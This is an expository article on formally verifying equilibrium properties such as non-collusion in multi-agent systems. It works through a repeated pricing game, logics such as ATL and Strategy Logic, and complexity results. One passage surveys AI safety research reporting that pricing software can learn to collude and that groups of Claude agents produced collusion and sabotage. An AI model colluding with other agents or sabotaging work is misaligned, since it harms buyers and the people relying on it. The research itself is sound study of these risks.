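# Formal Verification of Equilibrium Properties in Multi-Agent Systems, and Its Limits

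## What a verifier checks, and what changes when agents respond to each other

Formal verification means proving, usually with the help of software, that a system has a stated property. Unlike testing, which samples a system's behaviour, a proof covers all of it. The proof is about a mathematical model that includes only the parts of the system its author thinks matter, so a valid proof can still be worthless if the model is wrong.

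A multi-agent system consists of several programs that act for different owners and respond to one another, such as bidders in an online auction or the pricing software of rival shops. Some important properties of these systems depend on more than one program. For example, whether two shops' software keeps prices above the competitive level depends on how the two programs interact, and whether the arrangement lasts depends on what each shop would gain by installing different software. To check such properties, a verifier needs a description of each agent's preferences, which ordinary verification does not require.

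### Runs, formulas and counterexamples

*Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) describes model checking as the most successful approach to verification so far. In model checking, an algorithm decides whether every behaviour of a finite model satisfies a formula. The model has finitely many states, a starting state, labels that record what is true in each state, and arrows from each state to its possible successors. A run is an infinite path along the arrows.

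Suppose a machine has three states, Idle, Busy and Crash, and starts in Idle. From Idle it can stay or move to Busy. From Busy it can stay, return to Idle or move to Crash. It never leaves Crash. One run of this machine is Idle, Busy, Idle, Busy and so on forever. Another is Idle, Busy, and then Crash forever.

In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic as a language for stating claims about runs. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds four operators to ordinary logic: X ("in the next state"), F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). The formula G ¬crash, "always not crash", holds on a run when no state in it is labeled crash. A model satisfies a formula when the formula holds on all of the model's runs, so the algorithm looks for a single run that violates the formula.

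To check G ¬crash, the model checker runs a simple search from Idle. It follows every arrow, records each state it reaches, and stops if one carries the label crash. Here it finds the path Idle, Busy, Crash and returns it as a counterexample, which an engineer can read and act on. If the engineer removes the arrow from Busy to Crash, the search ends after two states, neither labelled crash. This proves that G ¬crash holds for all of the system's infinitely many runs, because no run can leave the set of reachable states.

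Other formulas can be violated only by an infinite run. "The machine always eventually returns to Idle", or G F idle, fails on a run that enters Busy and stays there forever, but no finite part of that run shows the violation. For such formulas, the model checker translates the negation of the formula into a small automaton, steps it through the model and looks for a loop that the automaton accepts. This is enough in a finite model because, if any run violates the formula, some violating run consists of a finite path followed by a loop. Checking time grows linearly with the size of the model and exponentially with the length of the formula. Formulas are usually short, so the main difficulty tends to be the size of the model. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combined states.

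### Which of the possible runs will happen

A verifier can treat a multi-agent system in the same way. Each agent's options become arrows, and the model checker reports what the agents could do together. Wooldridge and colleagues accept that this can be useful but argue that it leaves out a lot, because agents choose their moves in pursuit of goals, which means many possible runs will never occur. Their example is eBay, where auctions have a fixed deadline and bidders often wait until the last possible moment to bid, a tactic called sniping. A model of the auction's rules contains runs with early bids and runs with late ones, but the rules alone don't show that late bids are likely, and predicting sniping also requires knowing what bidders want.

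Wooldridge and colleagues also hold that a multi-agent system has no single standard of correctness, because each agent pursues its own owner's goals. That seems too strong, since a competition authority does have a standard for the whole market and can often write it as a formula φ. When agents respond to each other, the set of runs on which φ has to hold changes.

Game theory supplies that set. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy σᵢ for player i is a rule that maps what has happened so far to i's next action, possibly at random. A profile σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) contains one strategy for each player. Together these fix how the system behaves: they produce one run if the strategies are deterministic, and a probability distribution over runs if they are not. Write uᵢ(σ) for player i's payoff under the profile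 and σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′,

uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ).

In words, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The condition still allows two players to gain by changing their strategies together, and it can hold even when every player would prefer some other profile.

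Rational verification means checking whether the formula φ holds on some of the runs that equilibria produce (E-Nash) or on all of them (A-Nash). The inputs are the model, the formula and the players' preferences. A small example shows how much the answer can depend on the preferences.

### Two sellers

Two sellers each choose a High or Low price at the same time. The first number in each cell is seller 1's payoff and the second is seller 2's.

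| | Seller 2: High | Seller 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1: High** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Seller 1: Low** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the table, each seller earns 3, minus 2 if its own price is High, plus 5 if its rival's price is High. Setting a High price therefore costs a seller 2 and gives its rival 5, whatever price the rival sets.

If the sellers meet only once, Low and Low is the only equilibrium, because each seller saves 2 by going Low no matter what the other chooses. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Like the two suspects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each seller does better with the selfish choice whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had made it.

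Now suppose the sellers compete over infinitely many rounds, and each can see all past prices. Future payoffs are discounted by a factor δ between 0 and 1, so a payoff of 1 is worth δ today if it comes in the next round, δ² if it comes in the round after that, and so on. A payoff of c in every round is then worth c/(1−δ) in total. The discount factor can represent how patient the sellers are, or the probability that the market survives to another round.

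Consider the strategy "High until someone goes Low, then Low for ever". If both sellers follow it, each earns 6 in every round, worth 6/(1−δ). A seller who undercuts earns 8 once and 3 in every later round. The profile is an equilibrium exactly when

6/(1−δ) ≥ 8 + 3δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying through by 1−δ gives 6 ≥ 8 − 5δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.4. A seller who waits before undercutting only postpones the same gain or loss. The strategy of answering any deviation with a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium goes back to *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971).

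This leaves open whether some cleverer arrangement could keep prices High when δ is below 0.4. None can. Take any equilibrium, and let S be the expected discounted number of High prices that the two sellers between them will charge from the current round on. Let S′ be the same count taken from the next round on. Either seller could switch to Low for good. The switch saves it 2 for every High price it was going to charge. It puts at risk at most 5 for every High price the rival was going to charge from the next round on, since the rival's current price cannot react in time. In equilibrium neither seller gains from the switch, so for each of them the saving is no larger than the possible loss. Adding the two conditions gives

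2S ≤ 5δS′, or S′ ≥ (2/5δ) × S.

When δ is below 0.4, the factor 2/(5δ) is greater than 1, so if S, the count of High prices still to come, were positive, it would have to grow by at least that factor every round. It cannot grow forever, because it is at most 2/(1−δ), the value when both sellers charge High in every round. So S = 0, and every equilibrium stays at Low. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of jump at δ = 1/2. Below 1/2 the players defect in every round of every equilibrium, and at 1/2 many more equilibria appear.

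An ordinary model checker does not take into account what the sellers earn or how patient they are (δ). Its model of the market needs a starting state and one state for each pair of prices the sellers last charged, with arrows from every state to all four pairs. The formula G ¬(high₁ ∧ high₂), "the sellers never both charge High", fails in that model, and a single round in which both charge High is the counterexample. It fails at both δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, because δ is not part of the model. But δ does affect the claim "no equilibrium is collusive", where a collusive outcome is one in which both sellers charge High in at least one round. This claim is true at δ = 0.39 and false at δ = 0.4, although the sellers have the same moves in both cases. A verifier therefore cannot settle it from a complete description of the market's possible behaviour without also knowing what the sellers earn and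 how patient they are.

### Empty threats and small temptations

The choice of equilibrium concept matters too. A seller playing tit for tat charges High in the first round and then copies its rival's previous price. Against such a rival, each Low price gains a seller 2 now and costs it 5δ one round later, so for any δ above 0.4, two sellers playing tit for tat are in a Nash equilibrium with High prices throughout.

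But suppose the rival goes Low once by mistake. Tit for tat requires a Low price in reply. By the same arithmetic, that reply is a bad move, because a High price would lose 2 now but gain 5δ in the next round, when the rival answers with High. Each seller prices High for fear of a punishment that the other would rather not carry out.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes threats of this kind. It is a profile that remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the profile itself would never produce. In symbols, with h for a history and "| h" for payoffs counted from h onwards,

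uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ | h) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ | h) for every player i, every alternative σᵢ′ and every h.

The strategy "High until someone goes Low, then Low for ever" meets this stricter condition whenever δ is at least 0.4. Once both sellers are charging Low permanently, neither can gain by charging High alone, so the threat is credible.

An ε-Nash equilibrium loosens the requirement instead. No player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy:

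uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) + ε.

ε-Nash equilibrium is a useful concept because programs that compute or learn strategies often get close to an equilibrium without reaching one. But an arrangement can meet this looser definition even when δ is below the threshold for an exact equilibrium. At δ = 0.39, a seller who breaks the "Low for ever" arrangement gains about 0.08 in total over the payoff of about 9.8 from keeping to it, so the arrangement is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.1 but not an exact one.

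Worse, a fixed ε lets in behaviour that has nothing to do with threats. Let δ be 0.3, and let both sellers charge Low for three rounds and High in every round after that, whatever the other does. Each could gain 2 a round from the fourth round on by staying Low, but discounted to the first round, those gains total only 2δ³/(1−δ), again about 0.08. So this profile also counts as an ε-equilibrium at ε = 0.1. For any ε and δ above zero, delaying the High prices long enough produces a collusive ε-equilibrium, so the claim that none exists is false. A result about approximate equilibria therefore means little unless the verifier states when the gain from deviating is measured and in what units.

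### What patient players can sustain

The folk theorem extends the result for the two sellers to repeated games in general. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the pricing game this is 3, since a seller can always charge Low. According to the theorem, if the players are patient enough, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than its minimax value is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin proved the same for subgame-perfect equilibria, though with more than two players their result needs a technical condition that makes it possible to reward players for carrying out punishments. The payoffs can be unequal. For example, the two sellers could alternate between a round in which both charge High and a round in which only seller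 2 does, which gives them averages of about 7 and 3.5. If both charge Low forever after any departure, this is an equilibrium for every δ above 0.87.

Suppose φ rules out every pattern of prices that pays both sellers more than 3 on average. By the theorem, the claim that all equilibria satisfy φ is then false for patient enough sellers, and a verifier can establish this without examining the details of the market. The claim that some equilibrium satisfies φ is almost as easy to settle, since always charging Low is an equilibrium at every δ. Neither result predicts what the sellers will do, because the theorem gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over another.

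The patience it requires is also ordinary. A firm that values a payoff a year away at 90 per cent of the same payoff today, and sets a new price daily, has a δ of about 0.9997 per round. For market risk alone to push δ below 0.4, the chance of the market closing after each round would have to exceed 60 per cent.

A proof that no equilibrium is collusive will usually have to rest on some other feature of the market, such as a known final round. Both sellers go Low in the last round, so in the round before it they have no future cooperation to protect and go Low again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, at any δ. But a small doubt about the payoffs can break this argument. Fudenberg and Maskin show that if the players' payoffs are only almost certainly the stated ones, a long game with a fixed end can again support approximately any payoffs above the minimax values. The probability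 that the stated payoffs are wrong can be arbitrarily small, and which payoffs the game supports depends on the form of the doubt. A verifier who is nearly sure of the sellers' payoffs may therefore be unable to rule out collusion, even with a known final round.

The other candidates concern what sellers can see and who can enter. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) list the conditions under which economists expect collusion to be an equilibrium: a small group that interacts repeatedly, clear mutual gains, high barriers to entry, and the means to detect and punish cheating. The pricing game assumes all of these conditions, which competition authorities try to remove. In a sealed-bid auction, for instance, a cartel member can undercut the others without being detected immediately. In a container shipping case, the European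 Commission had carriers stop publishing non-binding statements about future prices. Both remedies limit what rivals can learn about each other without restricting the prices a firm may charge, so a model that leaves out what rivals can learn cannot show the remedies' effect.

AI safety researchers are interested in these questions because they expect some harms to come from groups of AI agents that each look acceptable alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list miscoordination, conflict and collusion among the main ways such groups fail. They warn that pricing software can learn to collude without any developer intending it, and they object that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. More recent experiments give some support to these concerns. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of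 Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated populations of identical language models that could see one another's opinions. They found that conformity can lock a population into the opposite of the view it reaches when opinions start evenly split. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of about 100 pairs of opinions fell in the range where their theory predicts such lock-in. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that none of the studies it reviews establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The agents in the conformity experiments were also locked in by imitation and had no payoffs, so an equilibrium check would not apply to them. Collusion is different because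 each agent can gain or lose by changing its own behaviour.

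## Ways to state that agents do not collude

The sentence "these sellers do not collude" has several formal versions, and a market can satisfy some of them while violating others. The versions can share one formula about prices. A collusive outcome is still a run of the pricing game in which both sellers charge High in at least one round, so its absence is

φ = G ¬(high₁ ∧ high₂).

The strategies σ₁ and σ₂ produce the run ρ(σ₁, σ₂), and ρ ⊨ φ means that φ holds on ρ. NE is the set of Nash equilibria, and BR(σ₁) is the set of seller 2's best responses to σ₁. The probability of failure that the verifier will accept is p.

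| Claim | Formula | Verdict in the pricing game |
|---|---|---|
| These two policies, run together, never produce a round with both prices High | ρ(σ₁, σ₂) ⊨ φ | Depends on the policies |
| No possible run contains such a round | ρ ⊨ φ for every run ρ | False at every δ |
| Neither seller can force such a round alone | ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩ F(high₁ ∧ high₂), and the same for seller 2 | True at every δ |
| No Nash equilibrium produces such a round (A-Nash) | ρ(σ) ⊨ φ for every σ in NE | True for δ below 0.4, false otherwise |
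| Some Nash equilibrium avoids such rounds (E-Nash) | ρ(σ) ⊨ φ for some σ in NE | True at every δ |
| With seller 1's policy fixed, every best response of seller 2 avoids such rounds | ρ(σ₁, σ₂) ⊨ φ for every σ₂ in BR(σ₁) | Depends on σ₁ and δ |
| Learning sellers eventually stop producing such rounds | Pr(F φ) ≥ 1 − p | Depends on the learning rules |

The claims also differ enormously in how much computation it takes to check them.

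### Running the policies together

The claim about two particular policies is the closest to ordinary testing. Two sellers who always charge Low satisfy it, but two who play tit for tat do not. However, tit for tat satisfies it against a rival who always charges Low, because it then charges High only in the first round. So nobody can certify a seller's software in this sense without specifying the rival software it will face.

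The claim also leaves open whether the owners will keep their policies. Against a rival who always charges Low, tit for tat gives up 2 in the first round and gets nothing in return, so its owner has a reason to replace it. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) treat this as a separate problem in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*. They ask whether every profile that fits a given description of policies is an equilibrium, where the description may be loose enough to cover many programs.

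A learning rule also maps what has happened so far to a next price, so it is formally a strategy. The claim about learning sellers is weaker only in that it allows High prices early on. Equilibrium analysis does not show whether it holds. Suppose each seller keeps its price after earning 6 or 8 and changes it after earning 1 or 3, a rule known as win-stay, lose-shift. Whatever the opening prices, both sellers charge High from the third round on. The rule does not depend on δ, so this happens even at δ = 0.1, where no equilibrium is collusive. If each seller instead picks the best one-round reply to its rival's last price, both charge Low from the second round on, even at δ = 0.9, where there are many collusive equilibria.

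### What a group of sellers can force

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) adds an operator for what a group of agents, called a coalition, can bring about. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that the members of C have strategies that make ψ true whatever the other agents do. In ATL, ψ contains a single temporal operator. The larger logic ATL* allows ψ to be any LTL formula, among others.

Seller 1 cannot force a round in which both prices are High, because seller 2 can always charge Low, but the two together can. When C contains every agent, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that some run satisfies ψ, so the claim that no coalition can force such a round is again the claim that no possible run contains one. The operator is more useful in larger markets, where a regulator might accept that three sellers could raise the market price together but still want a proof that no two of them can do it alone.

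ATL describes agents' abilities but not their motives. Either seller can prevent collusion by always charging Low, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩φ is true at every δ, but that gives neither seller a reason to do it. *Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) adds payoffs by attaching a threshold to the operator. A coalition must then have a single strategy that both enforces ψ and guarantees a given long-run average payoff. In the pricing game, seller 1 can rule out collusion while guaranteeing itself an average of 3 a round, which is the most it can guarantee. The formula still describes what a seller can secure against every behaviour of its rival, including irrational behaviour.

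### Fixing one seller's policy

A firm certifying its own software knows that software's policy but has to guess the policies of the other agents. Brice's thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose best policy would be to stay in the garage if every other driver conspired to kill the passenger. A guarantee against all possible behaviour can therefore demand too much, and it is more useful to prove that the car is safe among drivers who pursue their own aims.

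In this version, one player, called Leader, follows a fixed policy. The others respond rationally, so the Nash condition applies to them but not to Leader. The claim is that φ holds for every such response. With two sellers, where seller 1 is Leader, the claim covers every best response of seller 2.

Suppose Leader plays tit for tat. If δ is below 0.4, seller 2 does best by always charging Low, and φ holds. If δ is 0.4 or higher, always charging High is a best response, and φ fails. If Leader always charges Low, φ holds at every δ. It also holds at every δ if Leader always charges High, because seller 2's best response is then to always charge Low. Always charging High is a bad policy for Leader, but the claim does not require Leader to be rational.

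For this reason the verdict can differ from A-Nash in both directions. At δ = 0.9, a seller that always charges Low passes even though some equilibria are collusive. At δ = 0.3 no equilibrium is collusive, but some policies still fail. One of these, Leader, charges High in the first round, then High for ever if the rival also charged High in that round, and Low for ever otherwise. If seller 2 charges High in the first round and Low afterwards, it earns 6 and then 8 in every later round, worth about 9.43 in total. If it charges Low from the start, it earns 8 and then 3 in every later round, worth about 9.29. So under every best response to Leader, both sellers charge High in the first round. No Nash equilibrium contains Leader, because a seller using it would earn more by switching to another policy.

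The two kinds of claim are nevertheless closely related. Brice builds the fixed policy into the states of the game, so that Leader has no choices left, and shows that the claim then becomes a claim about all equilibria of the enlarged game.

### Comparing runs that did not happen

ATL* cannot express Nash equilibrium. Its operator expresses that one coalition has strategies that guarantee an outcome whatever the other agents do, whereas the Nash condition fixes the other players' strategies while one player tries alternatives. Expressing this requires a logic that can name strategies and reuse them. Strategy Logic does this by extending LTL with the quantifiers "there is a strategy x" and "for every strategy x", and a binding (i, x), which makes agent i follow x.

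Abate and co-authors (2021), in a survey of rational verification, use it to state that a Nash equilibrium exists. They assume that each agent i has a goal γᵢ, a temporal formula that a run either satisfies or does not. For two sellers, with ∃ and ∀ for the two quantifiers, their formula is

∃x₁ (1, x₁) ∃x₂ (2, x₂) ( (¬γ₁ → ∀y₁ (1, y₁) ¬γ₁) ∧ (¬γ₂ → ∀y₂ (2, y₂) ¬γ₂) ).

The formula first assigns a strategy to each seller, then imposes a condition on each seller. If seller 1's goal fails on the resulting run, it must also fail for every alternative strategy y₁. The binding (1, y₁) replaces only seller 1's strategy, so seller 2 remains bound to x₂. A seller whose goal already holds has nothing to gain, so the formula requires nothing more of it. Adding "∧ φ" inside the outer brackets gives E-Nash. Changing both ∃ to ∀ and adding "→ φ" after the outer brackets gives A-Nash.

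Goals that are either met or not met represent profit only crudely. Suppose each seller's goal is to earn at least 6 in every round, which for seller 1 means G high₂. If each seller charges High whatever the other does, both meet their goals, so their strategies count as an equilibrium. With the actual payoffs, either seller would undercut, because it would earn 8 instead of 6 and face no punishment. A formula that captures this incentive has to compare a seller's earnings on one run with its earnings on another. Standard Strategy Logic lacks the payoff terms needed for this comparison, as Najib points out.

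The need for a comparison arises in more than one logic. Two sellers playing tit for tat produce the same run as two who charge High unconditionally, since every seller charges High forever. The tit-for-tat pair is in equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.4, but the unconditional pair never is. No formula about that run alone can distinguish the pairs, because they differ only in what would have happened after a Low price.

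Computer security has a similar problem. A program does not leak a secret if any two runs that differ only in the secret produce the same public output, so a single run cannot reveal a leak. In 2008 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for a property of a whole set of runs. Refuting an equilibrium also takes two runs, the one the profile produces and one in which some player does better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. A logic for equilibria therefore needs to quantify over strategies as well as compare runs. Raven Beutner and Bernd Finkbeiner combined both abilities in Hyper Strategy Logic (2024), where one formula can relate the runs of several profiles.

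### When there are no equilibria

A claim about all equilibria is true when there are none, which can happen in very small markets. Suppose seller 1 wants the two opening prices to match and seller 2 wants them to differ. If the sellers don't randomise, one of them always fails and could have succeeded by switching price, so there is no equilibrium. A-Nash then holds for both "the sellers never both charge High" and "the sellers always both charge High".

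Brice gives a subtler case, in which payoffs are long-run averages and rational responses must be subgame-perfect. Alice and Bob take turns in a loop. Alice can leave on her turn, after which both average 1. Bob can leave on his, after which both average 2. If neither ever leaves, Alice averages 0 and Bob 3. A third player, Leader, has no moves and always gets 0.

This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. If Alice planned never to leave from some point on, Bob would stay in the loop for his 3, and Alice would do better to leave. So however long the loop has lasted, Alice must plan to leave on some later turn. Bob, moving just before that turn, would leave first, since 2 is better than the 1 he would otherwise get. But then Alice would do better to stay on any earlier turn when she planned to leave, because she would get 2 from Bob's exit. Since she must always have a later exit planned,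 this rules out every exit she plans, which is a contradiction.

The claim that Leader gets more than 1 against every rational response is true even though Leader always gets 0, because there are no rational responses. Brice calls this the temptation of chaos. The name fits best when someone is searching for a policy rather than checking a given one. A Leader with unlimited memory can reward another player for making a move eventually but as late as possible. The other player can then always do better by waiting longer, so no best response exists and the policy passes any test of this form. An automated search for "safe" policies could therefore settle on one that merely makes rational behaviour impossible.

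Brice's repair is to require the claim to hold for all responses that are as rational as possible. In these responses, no player other than Leader can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy after any history, where ε is the smallest value for which such responses exist. Brice and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has a smallest ε. In the example it is 1, and the claim that Leader gets more than 1 becomes false, as it should.

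This repair can be imprecise, though, because the tolerance that one player needs also applies to all the others. Alice loses only 1 by looping forever instead of leaving, and only 1 by leaving before Bob does. Bob loses only 1 by leaving instead of looping forever. At ε = 1 all three endings therefore count as rational enough, and the check covers every outcome of the game, much like ordinary model checking.

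The pricing game always has an equilibrium, so an A-Nash check on it cannot pass vacuously. For other games, a verifier can also check that an equilibrium exists, or run the A-Nash check on a formula that no run satisfies. If that second formula passes, the game has no equilibrium and the original result is vacuous.

### Agreements and joint deviations

The Nash condition requires only that no seller can gain by deviating alone, whereas collusion involves sellers acting together. Two sellers who always charge Low satisfy the condition, although each would earn 6 a round instead of 3 if they agreed to switch.

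Cooperative game theory studies players who can make binding agreements. Its best-known solution is the core, the set of strategy profiles that no coalition has reason to abandon. *Cooperative concurrent games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) adapts the core to agents with temporal goals. A coalition has a beneficial deviation if all its members fail their goals and they have a joint strategy that achieves all of those goals, whatever the remaining agents do. In the paper's example, one agent controls p, another controls q, and both want p and q to be true for ever. If both keep their variables false, neither can achieve the goal alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It isn't in the core, because together they can keep both variables true.

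E-Core and A-Core are the problems of deciding whether φ holds on some or all of the runs produced by profiles in the core. Unlike A-Nash, A-Core can't be vacuously true, because the core is never empty. From any profile, a coalition with a beneficial deviation can switch to its new strategies and keep them, which guarantees its goals from then on. Each further deviation adds new members to this satisfied group, so the process must stop, and it stops at a profile in the core.

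ATL* can express these questions, even though it cannot express Nash equilibrium. The formula for E-Core is a disjunction over the possible sets of winners. Each disjunct requires some run on which φ holds and exactly those agents achieve their goals, and it requires ¬⟨⟨L⟩⟩(all goals in L hold) for every group L of losers. The operator ⟨⟨L⟩⟩ fits because it means that L has a strategy that works against every response by the other agents, as a deviation must. Najib notes that this encoding does not carry over directly to average payoffs, because whether a deviation is a gain then depends on the payoffs in the original profile.

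Using the core instead of Nash equilibrium can reverse the result for the pricing game. Here a joint deviation counts as beneficial if it gives every member of the deviating group more, whatever the others do. Always charging High is then in the core at every δ, because one seller acting alone can guarantee itself only 3 a round and no joint plan gives both sellers more than 6 each. No profile that satisfies φ is in the core. If the sellers never both charge High, they earn at most 9 a round between them. Either one of them averages less than 3 and does better alone by charging Low, or both can gain by charging High together more often. At δ = 0.3, therefore, every profile in the core is collusive, even though every Nash equilibrium is free of collusion. Which result matters depends on whether the sellers can be bound to an agreement. Courts generally refuse to enforce cartel contracts, which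 favours the Nash version for ordinary firms.

In both versions, only the players' own gains count, but a competition authority cares about harm to buyers. Brice studies strong secure equilibria, which address harm to outsiders directly. When a coalition deviates, the other players keep their strategies, including any punishments those strategies contain. The deviation is harmful if it leaves every member of the coalition at least as well off and makes someone outside it worse off. A strong secure equilibrium is a profile with no harmful deviation.

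Brice applies the idea to exchange between parties who don't trust one another. Three agents trade items indefinitely, and each in turn acts as the go-between for the other two. The go-between could help one trader cheat the other, but it would gain nothing by doing so, and the victim would stop trading with both of them. A go-between who cares about future trade therefore has no reason to help.

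In the pricing example, add a buyer who makes no moves and is worse off the more High prices the sellers charge. Always charging Low is then not a strong secure equilibrium at any δ, since the two sellers can move to High together, gain 3 a round each and harm the buyer. "High until someone goes Low, then Low for ever" is one when δ exceeds 0.4, because the buyer is already as badly off as possible and a seller who undercuts hurts itself. So the concept only protects outsiders from becoming worse off than they already are. A verifier has to combine it with a requirement such as φ, which Brice's version of the decision problem allows.

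### High prices with innocent causes

All these versions share the flaws of φ, which describes collusion poorly. For example, φ does not exclude collusion in which the sellers take turns, with one charging High and the other Low in each round, and both charge Low forever if either breaks the pattern. The sellers never both charge High, so φ holds, but patient sellers average about 4.5 each, well above the 3 they earn by competing. This arrangement is a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.4. The stricter formula G(low₁ ∧ low₂) excludes turn-taking, but a single unprofitable High price by one seller also violates it.

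The formula also flags sellers who are not colluding. Suppose costs change so that each seller earns 3 less in any round where it charges Low. Charging High now earns a seller 1 more than charging Low, whatever its rival does. Two sellers who ignore each other will charge High in every round, even if the market lasts only one round. Two colluding sellers produce the same run under the original payoffs, so no formula about prices alone can distinguish the two markets.

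The markets differ in why a High price is profitable. Under the original payoffs, each High price costs the seller 2 in the current round, and only the rival's later prices can make up for it. Under the new payoffs, a High price is profitable without that later compensation. A better definition of collusion would therefore require that a seller passes up a gain in the current round and that its rival would have lowered prices if the seller had taken it. The second condition isn't enough alone, since competitors also match one another's price cuts. This definition covers turn-taking and excludes the sellers with changed costs. It also covers the win-stay, lose-shift sellers, who respond to undercutting with a round of Low prices although neither has planned a punishment. Whether their behavior should count as collusion is as much a legal and moral question as a technical one.

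Applying the definition requires the payoffs and the policies, or at least a way to find out how a rival would have reacted. Price records show only what happened. An auditor who has those records and knows the payoffs can still compute a seller's regret, which takes the rival's actual prices as given. Sellers who charge High throughout each have a regret of 2 a round under the original payoffs and none under the changed ones.

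## Theorems on what can be decided, and at what cost

The difficulty of checking a claim about equilibria depends mostly on whether the claim concerns one profile or all of them. Complexity theory measures difficulty by how an algorithm's running time or memory grows with n, the length of its input, which here consists of the model, the agents' preferences and the formula.

- P: an algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in n.
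- NP: every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- ∃R: the problem reduces to whether some system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers.
- PSPACE: an algorithm solves the problem with memory polynomial in n, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME: an algorithm solves the problem in time 2^p(n), for some polynomial p.
- 2EXPTIME: an algorithm solves the problem in time 2^(2^p(n)), for some polynomial p.

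Each class contains the ones listed before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm, however long it runs, gives the right answer on every input. A double exponential grows much faster than a single one. For n = 10, 2^n is 1,024, while 2^(2^n) has 309 digits.

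### Checking a single profile

Suppose a verifier must decide whether a profile of strategies is an equilibrium, where each strategy is a finite machine whose states serve as its memory. For each agent in turn, the verifier fixes the other agents' machines and computes the best payoff that agent could get. The fixed machines are then effectively part of the environment, so each computation is a decision problem with a single agent. The profile is an equilibrium if no agent can get more than its current payoff.

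In the pricing game, the strategy "High until someone goes Low, then Low for ever" needs a machine with two states, one before the first Low price and one after it. To check two copies against each other, the verifier solves a two-state decision problem for each seller, which again gives the threshold δ ≥ 0.4.

When agents have LTL goals, the single-agent problem is ordinary model checking. An agent that already achieves its goal has nothing to gain. For an agent that does not, the verifier checks whether some run of the model combined with the other agents' machines would achieve the goal. The combined system can have exponentially many states, but the search can generate them as it goes and keep only a few in memory. The check is PSPACE-complete, as is LTL model checking.

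Chance moves turn the single-agent problem into a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on both the agent's action and chance. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, show that the check takes polynomial time if every strategy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Memory and long deadlines make the check harder. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, study games that end after a known number of rounds, in which each agent wants to reach one of its goal states. The input gives the number of rounds in binary, so a short input can describe a very long game. They prove that checking a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, whereas checking a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE.

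A Nash equilibrium is harder to check than a subgame-perfect one, even though subgame perfection is the stricter condition, because the verifier has to consider different deviations. For subgame perfection, it only has to check that, after every history, no agent gains by changing one action and then returning to its strategy. All the payoffs in that comparison come from the given profile, and Rajasekaran and Vardi find that the verifier can compute them largely in parallel. For a Nash equilibrium, the verifier also has to consider agents that change several actions in a row. These changes can lead to situations where the agent's given strategy is a poor one, so the verifier has to find the agent's best continuation there too. Each best continuation depends on the next one, so the verifier has to compute them in sequence. Checking a Nash equilibrium in these games is therefore about as hard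 as computing a subgame-perfect one.

### From one profile to every equilibrium

A-Nash covers infinitely many profiles, with no limit on the memory their strategies use, so the verifier cannot check them one at a time. But an algorithm for either A-Nash or E-Nash also solves the other, because φ holds in all equilibria exactly when no equilibrium satisfies ¬φ.

Both problems are hard because they contain an older one, LTL synthesis. This is the problem of deciding whether a controller that sets some variables in every round can guarantee a formula ψ, however the environment sets the others. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that it is 2EXPTIME-complete. It becomes a question about equilibria when the controller and the environment are treated as the two players of a game, with goals ψ and ¬ψ.

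If some equilibrium satisfies ψ, the environment has missed its goal and, by the equilibrium condition, could not achieve it by changing strategy. So the controller's strategy guarantees ψ. Conversely, if a controller strategy guarantees ψ, it forms an equilibrium with any strategy of the environment, because ψ already holds and the environment cannot change that. The controller can therefore guarantee ψ exactly when the A-Nash claim "all equilibria violate ψ" is false. An algorithm for A-Nash would solve synthesis, so A-Nash is 2EXPTIME-hard.

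The reduction fails with the claim "all equilibria satisfy ψ" when the players move simultaneously. The game about matching opening prices has no equilibrium, so the claim holds vacuously even though the controller cannot guarantee a match.

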